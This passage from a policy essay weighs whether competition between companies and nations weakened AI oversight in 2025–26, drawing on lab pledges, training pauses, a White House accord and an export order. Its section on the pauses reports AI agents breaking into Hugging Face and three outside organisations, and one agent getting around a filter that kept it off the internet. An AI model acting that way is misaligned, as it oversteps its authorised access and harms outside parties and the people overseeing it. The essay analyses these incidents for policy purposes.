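The competitors were mainly other American companies. Even if China had no AI industry, Anthropic would have had much the same reason to drop its pledge, because it would still be competing with OpenAI, Google and xAI and could lose customers, researchers and investors to them during a long pause. Chinese developers would become the main obstacle to a pause only if the American companies had agreed to stop together or a law had made them stop. Neither has happened, so this case is good evidence that commercial competition weakens oversight but poor evidence that rivalry between blocs does. Amodei's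 2023 testimony makes it likely that the company had China in mind too.

Pressure from the Pentagon is a less likely explanation, even though the new policy took effect three days before Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic did not give way on that. The company may also have found it hard to define "adequate" safeguards.

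If every developer paused only when it had a significant lead, at most one company would have to pause, and in a close race none would. Gan's model gives Anthropic's reasoning some support, because one laboratory's restraint achieves much less in it than a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model supports it less, because rivals in that model slow down in response to a credible promise.

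In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate its speed. This is consistent with dropping the pledge, since a coordinated limit would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

### The pauses after the break-ins

Two companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 without waiting for a common rule. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

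OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The company announced a wider pause covering the training and testing of its most capable models and any work in which those models used other software. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

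In each case the company gave the behaviour of its own systems as the reason, and no foreign rival was involved. The pauses count against the simplest version of the thesis, in which a company in a close race never slows down. A company also has selfish reasons to pause after an accident. Its agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them deliberately, and lawsuits, investigations or frightened customers could hurt it more than a few weeks' delay.

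The August pauses were short, however, and the companies decided when to end them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. The September pause was broader, and OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. But the managers who would gain from restarting would also decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

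Anthropic dropped its promise when the danger was still hypothetical, but both companies paused after real break-ins. Competition may weaken precautions against future accidents more than it weakens the response to one that has just happened. But responding afterward would help little if the first serious accident were also the worst one.

### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 directly addressed the break-ins. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that, under one provision, companies should ensure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The accord formally strengthened developer oversight, but the signatories' auditors have no common test to apply and, as Gan notes, the signatories don't have to publish the results.

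The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore doesn't bind even all the American competitors.

The timing suggests a political motive. The midterm elections were five weeks away, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the Federal Trade Commission was conducting an investigation. Trump and the companies could use a voluntary agreement to show concern without waiting for a law. Trump also backed the rapid construction of data centres at the same event, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so he evidently saw no conflict between safety controls and a faster build-up.

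The accord is weak evidence against the thesis because it is voluntary. The commitments require little of the companies, and a government that feared losing a race could easily accept them. The accord doesn't settle whether Congress should later turn them into law. If Congress did, the administration would have to choose between the audits and its objection to "burdensome" rules.

The government's own checks on frontier models are modest too. Trump's June 2026 order set 30 days of voluntary early access for testing new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). By September the White House still hadn't published its framework for these reviews. A group of organisations asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*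 (2026), arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

### The June order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

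Officials cited national security but gave few details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company said it had received only "verbal evidence" and that the flaw was narrow. Two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but it objected that this order did not follow fair, fact-based procedures.

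The order was clearly stricter than earlier American policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, calls it a reversal. For years Washington had restricted the chips and tools used to build AI, but now it controlled who could use a finished product. LBC describes this as a major escalation of efforts to limit what foreign adversaries can do with AI, so rivalry probably contributed. However, Anthropic's account of the order names no country.

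It is less clear whether the order made anyone safer. An American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one, while a safety researcher at Anthropic could have lost access because of her nationality. As described, the order would also have covered British officials who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which did more to stop misuse than the ban required. An order to repair the flaw and let independent testers check the repair would have addressed the danger more directly.

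The government may also have been punishing a company it disliked. It was already in dispute with Anthropic over military use, and the California judge later found that it had retaliated against the company. But her ruling did not concern the June order, and LBC reported that relations had begun to improve before the order was issued. Anthropic continued its business in such models after the suspension, and by 1 September it had released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1.

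### Which cases support the thesis

The last column of the table concerns only the claim that rivalry between blocs weakens oversight.

| Case | Change in oversight | Foreign rival named? | Strongest other explanation | Support for the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | State: looser | No, but the White House cited US leadership | Promise made in 2024 | Weak |
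| Campaign against state laws, 2025–26 | State: looser in places, mostly attempted | Yes | Business costs, dislike of regulation | Moderate |
| Trump's refusal of guardrails, September 2026 | State: no new rules | China, in refusing to cooperate | Dislike of regulation | Weak |
| EU postponement, July 2026 | State: delayed | No | Late standards, American pressure | Weak |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Developer: looser | No, competitors in general | Commercial rivalry | Weak, but strong for companies |
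| Training pauses, August and September 2026 | Developer: tighter | No | Accidents, fear of lawsuits | Some evidence against |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Developer: tighter on paper | No | Accidents, elections | Little either way |
| June order on Anthropic's models | State: more control | Foreign nationals in general | Security flaw, dispute with the company | Against a general loosening |

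This section covers cases that attracted attention and that people discussed in terms of competition, so it may overstate how often competition is the cause. The table would not include a ministry that quietly drops an inspection to save money, or an official who keeps a rule because a rival's accident frightened her. Most of the cases are American, partly because American officials explain themselves in public more than Chinese officials do.

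Officials' stated reasons can overstate or understate the role of competition. The chip sales suggest that American officials cited China partly as a pretext for opposing state laws. European officials may have worried about foreign competitors more than they admitted, since late standards are a less embarrassing reason for delay.

Anthropic's policy is the most convincing case of competition weakening oversight, because under its terms the decision to pause depends directly on how close a competitor is, but that competitor may be a domestic company. The campaign against state laws is the best example involving rivalry between blocs, though it has so far led to more lawsuits and proposals than repealed rules. None of these cases clearly shows a government dropping a safeguard on frontier AI because a foreign rival had moved ahead.
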